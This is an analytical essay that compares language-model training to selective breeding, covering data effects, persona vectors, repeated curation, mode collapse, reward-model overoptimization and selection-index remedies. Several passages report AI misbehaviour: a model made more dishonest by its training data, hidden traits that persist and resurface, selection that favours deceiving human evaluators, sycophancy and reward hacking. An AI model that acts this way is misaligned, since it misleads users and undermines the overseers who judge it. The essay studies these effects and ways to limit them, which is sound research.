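People are poor at predicting what a dataset will do to a model. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. When machine learning researchers read examples from 64 such datasets and tried to identify a behaviour the data would cause, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary data have surprising effects. Ye and colleagues also mention an example from outside the laboratory, in which data for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 were found, after its release, to have made it more dishonest.

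In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, a more systematic approach based on activity inside the network. They have a model write some answers that show a trait and some that do not, then subtract the average activity for the second set from the average for the first. The result is a direction that represents the trait. To assess a dataset, they measure how much further its answers lie along that direction than the answers the model would have given itself. Training on datasets with a larger difference tended to cause a larger shift in the trait.

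If the dataset consists of answers someone chose from the model's own samples, this measure is the selection differential of an internal trait. A developer can calculate it before training, and it may be more sensitive than reading the answers when the trait shows up subtly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a forecast that requires no trait direction. They averaged a model's internal activity over a dataset it had not been trained on, added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. The datasets came from experiments on hidden preferences, and neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data found anything suspicious. The table shows how often, in percent, one 14-billion-parameter model named each favourite.

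| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

Three of the four predicted directions are right, but the predicted sizes are less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result as the forecast, which a developer could not do without already knowing the actual outcome. The model's preference for New York fell after training on the biased data, but it also fell, to 0.8%, after training on ordinary data, so the fall came from fine-tuning itself. The preference was slightly higher after training on the biased data than after training on the ordinary data.

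Persona vectors also cannot flag a fault unless someone has prepared a direction for it, so someone would have had to think of goblins in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out this limitation after using eight persona vectors to compare two ways of teaching a model false facts. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets of training data on every fact. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies a sycophancy direction to the data from each training stage and treats a high reading only as a suggestion that the data strengthen sycophancy.

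### Breeding animals or training one

How closely AI development resembles breeding affects what people expect of future models. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and dominant creatures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that domestication is the better comparison. People domesticate an animal population by controlling its reproduction, and they still decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. Many dog breeds are gentle because breeders did not breed from dogs that bit.

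Training closely resembles domestication because developers choose both the tasks and what counts as success, whereas natural selection has no criterion apart from leaving descendants. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They also say their argument would fail if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision.

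The comparison is less reassuring about traits that nobody is watching for. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but developers can do this only if someone notices the signs. The goblins spread through several models even though one company controlled every stage of their reproduction. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones receive computing power. Harris concludes that if deceiving the human evaluators helps a system succeed, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests that objective tests would reduce the risk. They would remove the reward for fooling a person, but the arithmetic hints show that an error-free answer checker can still select for an unwanted habit.

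A more basic objection to the comparison is that a breeder who refuses to breed from aggressive dogs changes which dogs exist, while a developer who penalizes aggressive answers adjusts a single network until such answers become rare where the penalty applied. This is closer to teaching one dog not to bite. The dog may still want to, and may bite when its owner is away. On this view, training teaches the model which outputs are penalized, and perhaps how to recognize the situations in which they are, rather than removing anything from a gene pool.

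Some evidence supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for several personas form very early in pretraining, in one case within the first 0.22%. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed a persona but did not erase the direction. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten successive students using only numbers. The last students still mentioned owls in 21% of their answers under the usual system prompt, but in none of 180 answers without it. Yet their internal activity remained shifted towards the owl-loving teachers on every test question. Adding a student's shift to an untreated model made that model mention owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

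This shows that a trait can persist unseen, but not that the model had learned to hide it, since nobody had penalized owls. Nief and colleagues' result with wolves suggests a simpler explanation, that a habit learned under one prompt may not appear under another.

The objection also overstates how thoroughly breeding removes faults. Suppose a fault appears only in animals with two copies of a gene variant, and the variant makes up 10% of the copies in the flock, so that one animal in 100 shows the fault. If the farmer never breeds from affected animals and the others mate at random, the variant still makes up 5% of copies after ten generations. Only one animal in 400 then shows the fault, but nearly one in ten carries the variant without showing it. The fault can reappear when two carriers happen to mate, whereas a hidden habit in a model can reappear whenever a user's prompt resembles the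 one under which the model learned it.

The results on selection intensity and covariance do not depend on this dispute, because they concern how often different outputs occur, regardless of whether the rejected outputs came from many animals or from one network. If unsupported claims are more common among the drafts people choose, a model that learns to produce similar drafts will make more such claims.

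Inferences about the model itself are less certain. A breeder can use the heritability measured in a flock to predict the next response to selection, at least for a few generations. The corresponding ratio for a model, R/S, depends on the training method, its strength and the prompts, so it must be measured again when any of them changes. A model can also acquire traits from more sources than a lamb, which has two parents. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers borrow freely across lineages, and a model can learn from the outputs of several others. Finally, a breeder who sees no aggressive dogs in a large kennel can reasonably expect few aggressive puppies, but a developer who sees no aggressive answers to the training prompts has learned much less about how the model will respond to other prompts.

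## What happens when selection is repeated

A developer who has trained a model on chosen drafts can sample the new model, choose again and train a third. Each round adds to the effect of earlier ones but also reduces the variation that later rounds need. A reward model that tracked quality reasonably well in the first round may track it poorly by the tenth.

### Three rounds of best-of-4

Suppose the editor's ranking of drafts never changes, and each new model writes every draft as often as it appeared among those chosen in the previous round. In the first round, the best of n drafts falls below percentile u of the original model's output with probability uⁿ. The second model's drafts follow this same distribution, so the best of n of them falls below the same point with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After t rounds the power is n^t, so t rounds of best-of-n give exactly the same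 result as one round of best-of-n^t.

The table applies this to best-of-4 selection, with persuasiveness in standard deviations of the original drafts. The last column assumes, as before, that 10% of the original drafts contain an unsupported claim and that the tendency to overstate correlates at 0.3 with persuasiveness.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Average persuasiveness | Standard deviation among new drafts | Drafts with an unsupported claim |
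|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 16% |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 22% |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 10 | Best of 1,048,576 | 4.87 | 0.25 | 57% |

Each round of selection gains about 1.03 standard deviations of the drafts then on offer, but the drafts become more alike each round, so the gains shrink. Measured in standard deviations of the first round's drafts, three rounds gain 2.34 in total, compared with 3.09 if the drafts stayed equally varied. The tenth round adds only 0.28.

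Repeated selection can be strong without requiring many drafts. Ten rounds take 40 drafts for each one the editor finally keeps, whereas a single round of the same strength would take a million. The side effect also grows without requiring many drafts. No single round looks drastic, but after ten rounds most drafts contain an unsupported claim.

Real selection is weaker than this. An editor who makes new mistakes in every round does not apply a fixed ranking, and training that stops early passes on only part of each round's gain.

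### How far breeders can go

Breeders have long known that selection reduces variation. In 1971 the geneticist Michael Bulmer worked out how this happens even when no gene variant becomes rarer. Sheep chosen for their wool resemble one another, so their lambs vary less, but much of the variation returns because each lamb gets a random half of each parent's genes. For a flock with a heritability of 0.3 whose owner breeds from the top quarter, Bulmer's equations give an increase in average wool per sheep of 0.30 kg in the first generation and 0.28 kg in the second, after which the increase settles near 0.26 kg per generation.

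Best-of-n with exact copying involves no reshuffling. One round of best-of-4 halves the variance in persuasiveness, and each later round reduces it further.

A closed flock also loses gene variants by chance. If it is equivalent to N_e randomly mating animals, chance removes a fraction 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variance in each generation. If the response shrinks at the same rate, the responses form a geometric series that sums to 2N_e times the first response. Alan Robertson derived this limit in 1960. With an N_e of 20 and a first response of 0.3 kg, the flock could gain at most 12 kg and would be halfway there after about 28 generations. Strong selection exhausts the variation sooner. But mutation adds new variation each generation, typically about a thousandth of the environmental variance, so a large population may never stop responding.

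The longest test is on maize at the University of Illinois. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins measured the oil in 163 ears of one variety, which averaged 4.7%, with about 6% in the oiliest. Hopkins and later researchers planted seed from the oiliest ears each year, and after about 100 generations the kernels contained around 20% oil. They selected a second line for low oil, and its oil content fell to around 1% or less, which left almost nothing to remove. After 48 generations, the researchers reversed the direction of selection in part of the high-oil line. Its oil content fell again, which showed that the plants still carried plenty of genetic variation.

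Robertson's limit matters little for language models, because a developer can draw a million drafts, and chance seldom eliminates anything common from a sample that large. The range of text a model can produce is a tighter limit. A draft with a probability of one in 10³⁰ will not turn up in practice, even though most models in principle give every possible text some probability.

The maize went far beyond the best of the original ears because mating combined favourable variants from different plants. Copying whole drafts has no such effect, but real training might, since a model that learns from one draft with a strong opening and another with a strong ending may start to write both in the same draft. The table is exact for a model that only copies, but repeated selection could take a model that generalizes further than the table suggests.

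### Training on the pictures that users pick

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) founded the theory of repeated curation in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their main example is Midjourney, whose users can ask for a larger version of one picture in each set of four. The JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users enlarged, so anyone who trains an image generator on it is training on human choices, without a reward model or a record of the rejected pictures.

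In the theory, a user sees K pictures drawn independently from the current generator. Each picture has a reward r, which measures how much users like it. The chance that the user picks picture k is:

e^(r_k) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_K))

Better pictures usually win, but not always. The next generator learns to reproduce the chosen pictures exactly, and then users choose again.

Suppose half of a generator's pictures are glossy and half are plain, and a user is three times as likely to pick any given glossy picture as any given plain one. With four pictures per request, the share of glossy pictures rises from 50% to 69% after one round, then to 84%, 93% and 97% over the next three. The gains shrink because less variation remains after each round.

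Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the generator can reach. A generator whose pictures vary widely in reward is therefore sure to improve quickly. Over many rounds the average approaches the maximum and the variance vanishes. If pictures with the highest reward have some positive probability at the start, the generator ends up producing only those, in their original proportions. The formula gives a minimum gain and not a forecast, and it applies to e^r and not to r itself.

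When K is very large, one round multiplies each picture's probability by e^r and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by e^(tr). Ideal RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t does the same. (Ferbach and colleagues call this weight β, but in the RLHF formulas given earlier, β stood for its inverse, the strength of optimization.) Ten generations of users picking their favourite pictures would therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1, although nobody meant to train on preferences. When K is small, selection has a weaker effect, since no picture can become more than K times as likely in one round.

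The result that variance vanishes assumes that reward has a maximum. If rewards followed a bell curve with no upper limit, multiplying by e^r would raise the average by the same amount every round and leave the variance unchanged. A strict best-of-4 choice would still reduce the variance, because it uses only the ranking. The assumption is reasonable, since real pictures presumably can't keep getting better without limit. How quickly variety disappears, however, depends on how decisively people choose.

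Adding real data in every round slows or stops the process. In the example with glossy pictures, suppose that half of each round's training data is real pictures, 50% of them glossy. The share of glossy pictures then settles at 66% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a mixture still raises the average of e^r above its starting level. They also prove a limit on how far the generator can move from the real data, provided that curated pictures make up less than 1/K of the training data. With four pictures per choice and one sixth of the data curated, the KL divergence from the real data cannot exceed 0.92 nats.

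The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. An image classifier stood in for the users. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images, as expected.

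In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. The reward did not specify a class, but some classes are easier to recognize than others, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven over the rounds. This is a clear example of a correlated response that builds up through repetition. When the researchers made two thirds of the training data real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

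### When models learn from each other

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, extend the theory to two models that train partly on each other's outputs. In every round, each model trains on a mix of real examples, unselected outputs and outputs that people chose. With enough real data, the two models settle into a stable state. The researchers then examine whether a larger share of chosen outputs would make a model's own users happier.

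More curation would help a single model that learns from its own users' choices. With two models it may not, because the other model's users may want something different, so some of the chosen outputs move the first model away from what its own users want. Even if the chosen outputs move it in roughly the right direction, the other model changes in response, which can turn an improvement into a loss. Zhang, Wei and Zhang prove that more curation helps if its direction is close enough to the one users want. How close it must be depends on how strongly the loop between the models distorts it.

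They illustrate the second reason with a model that writes captions and a model that makes images. The chosen captions push the caption model in a direction within 45 degrees of the one its users want, yet the net effect is in the opposite direction. The example is flawed because the two models would never reach the stable state with these numbers. Each round multiplies any deviation along one direction by about −1.6, so the deviation keeps growing.

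A gentler loop leads to the same conclusion. Suppose users want vivid captions, and their choices add one unit of vividness but remove one unit of accuracy each round. The image model learns from these captions, and the caption model then learns from its images. If each unit of missing accuracy lowers accuracy by half a unit and vividness by one unit in the next round, accuracy settles two units below its starting level. Vividness settles at 1 − 2 = −1, so choosing vivid captions eventually makes the captions duller than they were at the start.

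Zhang, Wei and Zhang experimented with two image generators that had conflicting goals. One scored higher for warm colours and the other for cool colours. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's data. This raised its score when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger. When both models trained heavily on each other's images, neither scored well, and extra curation made little difference.

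This is less paradoxical than the paper's title suggests. The added images included some from the cool model, so "more curation" partly meant more training on choices that reflected other people's preferences. A developer could avoid that by checking who made the choices in the data. The problem in the vividness example is harder to prevent, because the developer already uses only choices by the right users.

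A test with two small language models found no harm. One model summarized long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other's task, but its scores on its own task hardly changed.

The loop that spread goblins through OpenAI's training data stayed within one company. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short note on the loss of variety, describes a much larger loop. People use ChatGPT to generate, rate and rewrite text for training rival models, and those models pick up its habits even if they have had no preference training of their own.

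### Less varied answers

*Mode collapse* is the tendency of a trained model to give nearly the same answer every time when many different answers would do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The paper scored the diversity of the model's poems as 100% minus their average similarity in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preference labels.

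Preference training therefore removed about half of the remaining variety, but the earlier fine-tuning had already removed more. Results from other studies differ, more so for fine-tuning than for preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training sharply reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness always got answers with the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

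Repeated selection for any quality reduces variation in that quality. Preference labels may also reduce variety more directly, if people prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies that annotators had rated equally correct. The annotators tended to give higher marks for helpfulness to the reply that was more likely under a base model. The weight on likelihood was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

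If the reward includes α times the logarithm of a reply's probability, and the weight of the KL penalty is β, ideal RLHF raises the base model's probabilities to the power:

γ = 1 + α/β

This makes common replies more common and rare ones rarer, much as lowering the temperature does. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7. If two jokes were equally good but one was twice as likely as the other before training, it would be about 100 times as likely afterward.

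The true effect is probably much smaller. The researchers measured likelihood per token, but the formula uses the likelihood of the whole reply. If "per token" means an average, the matching weight for a reply of 100 tokens is only 0.0057, and γ is 1.06. That still matters when replies differ enormously in likelihood, but it would not by itself leave a model telling only one joke. Annotators may also have preferred the likelier replies because they were clearer, which a correctness rating would not measure.

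*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of sameness in model outputs. The study gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity score between 0.1 and 0.2. One model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

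Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to unrelated requests are too low a baseline, because any two replies to the same request share a subject and a format. They instead measured pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in one of the original study's tests. This leaves some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

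There was no human comparison either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked today. The researchers started a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Neither study compared models before and after preference training, so the evidence that selection contributes to the sameness comes mainly from studies like the one on Tulu 3.

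Lost variety also weakens later selection. If training halves the standard deviation of quality among a model's drafts, picking the best of 16 gains half as much as before. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked instruction-tuned models to choose at random between equally likely options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some of these requests, no available temperature setting could overcome the preference, so a user who regenerates the answer has little or no variety to choose from.

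Changing the prompt can recover some of the variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems at once, with a probability for each, diversity stayed around 30% through the later stages of training. Schaeffer and colleagues also found more varied replies after rewording the request. So the variation has become rare under the usual prompts, where most people make their choices, but it has not disappeared from the network as a gene variant can disappear from a flock.

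Developers increasingly use models as judges, which could strengthen the feedback loop if each generation of judges favoured predictable text more than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds little sign of this. Post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed how much it favoured predictable writing as a judge.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited range of replies. Suppose the best length is 300 words, but the reward model has seen mostly replies of 100 to 300 words, where longer ones were better, and has learned that longer is always better. The language model's replies average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. One round of best-of-4 raises the average to 251 words and three rounds raise it to 317, so the replies improve. After ten rounds the average is 444 words, which is further from the best length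 than the original 200, even though the reward model's score has risen in every round.

This decline is called *overoptimization*. Independent errors that follow a bell curve would only make the gain in quality smaller. Quality can fall only if the errors are heavy-tailed or, as in this example, if the link between score and quality changes as the outputs move away from those the reward model learned from.

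Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how stronger selection affects quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then selected replies with the smaller models. As selection became stronger, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

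Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the formula:

gain = d(a − b·d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the best stopping point is at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain disappears. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

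For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(a − b·ln d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not solve the problem in those methods and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

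Gao and colleagues also calculated that using k reward models in turn, each trained on fresh labels, would raise the final gain from reinforcement learning by b·d·ln k. In the example of reply length, a new reward model trained on 400-word replies would learn to score them as too long. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same between rounds, and the researchers did not test it.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but newer work supports the main point. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n overoptimizes at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate when n is well chosen, but can still fail in the same way when n is too large. True quality need not decline as selection gets stronger.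 *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible paths: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

How far selection can usefully go depends on how much the judge knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the gain in true quality can be no larger than roughly

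σ · √(2 · min(K, ln M))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is now the KL divergence, and M is the number of labelled comparisons. Each comparison introduces at most two new replies, so a developer with M comparisons can do no better than picking the best of about 2M candidates. The quality of the best candidate rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows. Once K exceeds ln M, the labels don't support any further gain from stronger selection.

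One test of this used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and then chose among up to 8,192 replies to each request. The highest true quality that selection reached grew in proportion to √(ln M), which fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either formula, the benefit of each extra comparison shrinks quickly. Under the first, 500 times as many comparisons raise the highest quality reached by only about 40%.

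Selective breeding stops changing a trait when useful variation runs out. A language model's outputs may still vary widely when selection stops helping, because the reward model's scores no longer reflect which of the remaining differences people would care about.

In both experiments, however, "true quality" was a score from another reward model. If people themselves overrate flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will still select for flattery, and its score will not fall. Gao and colleagues note that they did not measure this second gap, between what people label as better and what they actually want.

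### Whether best-of-n is safer than reinforcement learning

Some researchers argue that best-of-n is safer than reinforcement learning that moves the model equally far, as measured by KL divergence, because best-of-n only picks from what the original model writes. Traits that went together in the model's drafts therefore still go together in the chosen ones. If the score has a correlation of 0.8 with quality, the best of 1,000 drafts is 3.24 standard deviations above average in score and 2.6 in quality. Reinforcement learning changes the network, and if the network has partly separate mechanisms for being right and for sounding right, training might strengthen only the second. The score would then rise by the same 3.24 standard deviations without any gain in quality.

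However, ideal RLHF also reweights the original model's outputs, so in theory it preserves the same correlations. Extreme selection is not obviously safe either. A KL divergence of 30 nats corresponds to picking the best of nearly 30 trillion drafts, and the reward model could easily have badly misjudged the winner. Nobody samples that many drafts, but reinforcement learning can move a model that far, so in practice best-of-n may be safer mainly because people apply less selection pressure with it.

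Gao and colleagues found that as KL divergence increased, best-of-n raised true quality faster than reinforcement learning did, but quality also peaked and declined sooner. These measurements do not show best-of-n to be safer at equal KL divergence. Much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither the score nor quality, so equal KL divergence does not mean equally strong selection. The two methods' results were much more alike when compared at equal scores. Reinforcement learning at first gained less true quality for the same score, but eventually reached a higher peak.

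Aouad and colleagues found the same growth with √(ln M) for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But they calculated the reinforcement learning result by reweighting a fixed set of replies, without training a network, so the comparison cannot show whether real training breaks correlations. A direct test would be to train one model by reinforcement learning, select from another by best-of-n until both reach the same score, and compare how often unwanted traits appear in their outputs.

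## Ways to limit the side effects

When the editor always picks the most convincing of 16 drafts, the share of articles with an unsupported claim rises from 10% to 22%. Breeders have long dealt with the same kind of problem by scoring several traits together, setting minimum standards and keeping an unselected group for comparison. Developers can do the same with a model's outputs. A few of these methods have worked in experiments, but most are still proposals.

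### Scoring several traits together

A farmer who wants both more wool and heavier sheep has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, trace the standard solution to Smith, who proposed in 1936 that plant breeders rank candidates by a weighted sum of their traits. Hazel later named this sum the *selection index*. The best weights, b, solve the equation:

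Pb = Ga

P is the covariance matrix of the measured traits, G is the covariance matrix of the breeding values, and the vector a lists what one unit of each trait is worth. If the traits are uncorrelated, each trait's weight is its worth per unit times its heritability. Wool worth £4 a kilogram with a heritability of 0.3 gets a weight of 1.2, and body weight worth £1 a kilogram with a heritability of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.4.

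*Multiple Trait Selection* (Beavis and Lamkey, 2021) describes two simpler methods. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait to the desired level before moving on to the next. With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum for every trait and discards any animal that falls below one of them. According to Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, the index produced a larger response than either method in several comparisons. With an index, the breeder can keep an outstanding animal that would narrowly miss one of these minimums, because its strengths in other traits compensate.

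The equivalent for a language model is training on a weighted sum of reward signals. OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to such a mixture for GPT-4o. The weights are harder to choose than in farming, because accuracy and tact have no market price. Even breeders have no general method for setting the weights, which vary with time and place.

An index protects only the traits that someone has given a value. Beavis and Lamkey cite a finding that breeders lose little by ignoring correlations weaker than 0.3 when calculating the weights. But that loss is in total worth, which includes only the traits the breeder values. If the editor values convincingness at 1 and overstatement at 0, the index is the same as convincingness, and the share of articles with an unsupported claim still rises to 22%.

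### Holding one trait still

In 1959 Kempthorne and Nordskog showed how to improve some traits while keeping others unchanged. Their *restricted index* uses Smith's equation with the added condition that the index must have no covariance with the breeding values of the traits being kept unchanged.

The editor can use it to become choosier about convincingness without printing more unsupported claims. Let X be a draft's convincingness and Y its tendency to overstate, both in standard deviations and measured without error, with a correlation of 0.3. The editor ranks the drafts by:

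I = X − bY

The covariance of I with Y is 0.3 − b, so b must be 0.3 for the covariance to be zero. The variance of I is then 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and its standard deviation is 0.954. The covariance of I with X is also 0.91, so picking the draft with the highest I out of 16 raises convincingness by 1.77 × 0.91/0.954 = 1.69 standard deviations. This is about 5% less than the original gain of 1.77, and the share of articles with an unsupported claim stays at 10%.

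In general, the editor keeps a fraction √(1 − r²) of the gain, where r is the correlation. That fraction is 95% when r is 0.3, 80% when r is 0.6 and 44% when r is 0.9.

Beavis and Lamkey point out that holding a trait constant is the same as giving it a particular negative value in an ordinary index. In the editor's case, that value is −0.3 for overstatement. Overstatement rises if the penalty is smaller than this and falls if it is larger. With a penalty of 0.5, the gain in convincingness falls to 1.54 and the share of articles with an unsupported claim falls to about 5%.

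Restricting a trait that the breeder wants to improve can greatly reduce the overall gain. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement* compared an ordinary index with a restricted one for two traits that both contributed to net merit. The ordinary index gained 13.5% more merit when the traits were negatively correlated and 112.2% more when they were positively correlated. With a positive correlation, the best candidates tend to be good in both traits, and the restriction prevents the breeder from choosing them. A developer who keeps length fixed may similarly reject the drafts with the most useful detail.

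The restriction also fails if the breeder has the correlation wrong. *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* (Satoh, 2019) reproduces simulations in which one trait was supposed to fall by two units for every unit another gained. It fell by 2.1 units with the correct genetic correlation, and by 3.3 and 1.5 units with two biased estimates. Correlations among a model's drafts depend on the prompts and the sampling settings, so a developer would have to re-estimate b whenever these change.

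### Penalties on the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive a restricted index for RLHF. They consider every model that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the base model does. Among these, they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each reply that agrees with the false belief:

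λ* = max{0, (1/β) log(m¹/m⁰)}

As before, β is the strength of optimization, and m¹ and m⁰ are the averages of e^(βr) among the base model's agreeing and non-agreeing replies. Subtracting the penalty λ* from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies its weight by e^(−βλ*), which equals m⁰/m¹. The average weight of agreeing replies drops from m¹ to m⁰, which matches the other replies, so training leaves the share of agreeing replies unchanged. If training would have reduced agreement without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

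The right penalty depends on how strong the training is. The same formula works for any trait that an output either has or lacks, such as assertiveness. In the earlier example, half the drafts were assertive and scored 1, while the cautious drafts mostly scored 0 but occasionally 3. Keeping the assertive share at 50% requires a penalty of 0.83 when β is 0.1, 0.33 when β is 1, and none when β is 2. If a developer chose the 0.83 penalty in a test at β = 0.1 and kept it for training at β = 1, the share of assertive drafts would fall to 38%.

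For sycophancy, the penalty applies only to prompts that express a false belief, because otherwise it would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Using it therefore requires knowing which beliefs are false. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the base model already had. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all such prompts. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though the rate can still rise on some prompts.

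They did not train a model with either penalty, and they write that their analysis of mitigation "remains theoretical". They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That is good evidence that a penalty can reduce the trait it targets, but nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

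Soubki and colleagues suggest a more general penalty: subtracting λ times the score for any unwanted trait from the task reward. They did not test the idea and give no rule for choosing λ. The penalty would be hard to apply in their own experiment with arithmetic hints, because they measured sycophancy by comparing a model's answers to the same question under different hints, so no single answer has a sycophancy score to subtract. Penalizing answers that match the hint would be easier, but when 90% of the hints are right, this would also penalize 90% of the correct answers.

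Changing the training data did work in that experiment, where models trained with mostly wrong hints hardly copied them. In other trials, reversing up to 1,000 LMArena votes made a reward model safer, and adding real pictures to the training data slowed an image generator's loss of variety.

### Changing the rule for choosing

An editor can also keep the same scores but change the rule for choosing an output. The table compares several rules for the tram line example, with gains in standard deviations. The figures are calculations, not experimental results.

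| Rule | Gain in convincingness | Articles with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Most convincing of 16 | 1.77 | 22% |
| Most convincing of 4 | 1.03 | 16% |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 16 | 1.20 | 17% |
| Restricted index, 16 drafts | 1.69 | 10% |
| Most convincing of 16 that passes a fact-check | 1.63 | 0% |

The fact-check is an independent culling level, which works well here because a draft either contains an unsupported claim or does not. The editor can reduce the work by ranking the drafts first, checking the most convincing one and moving down the list only if it fails. On average, the editor then checks about 1.3 drafts per article instead of 16. The last two rows assume that the editor can detect overstatement perfectly.

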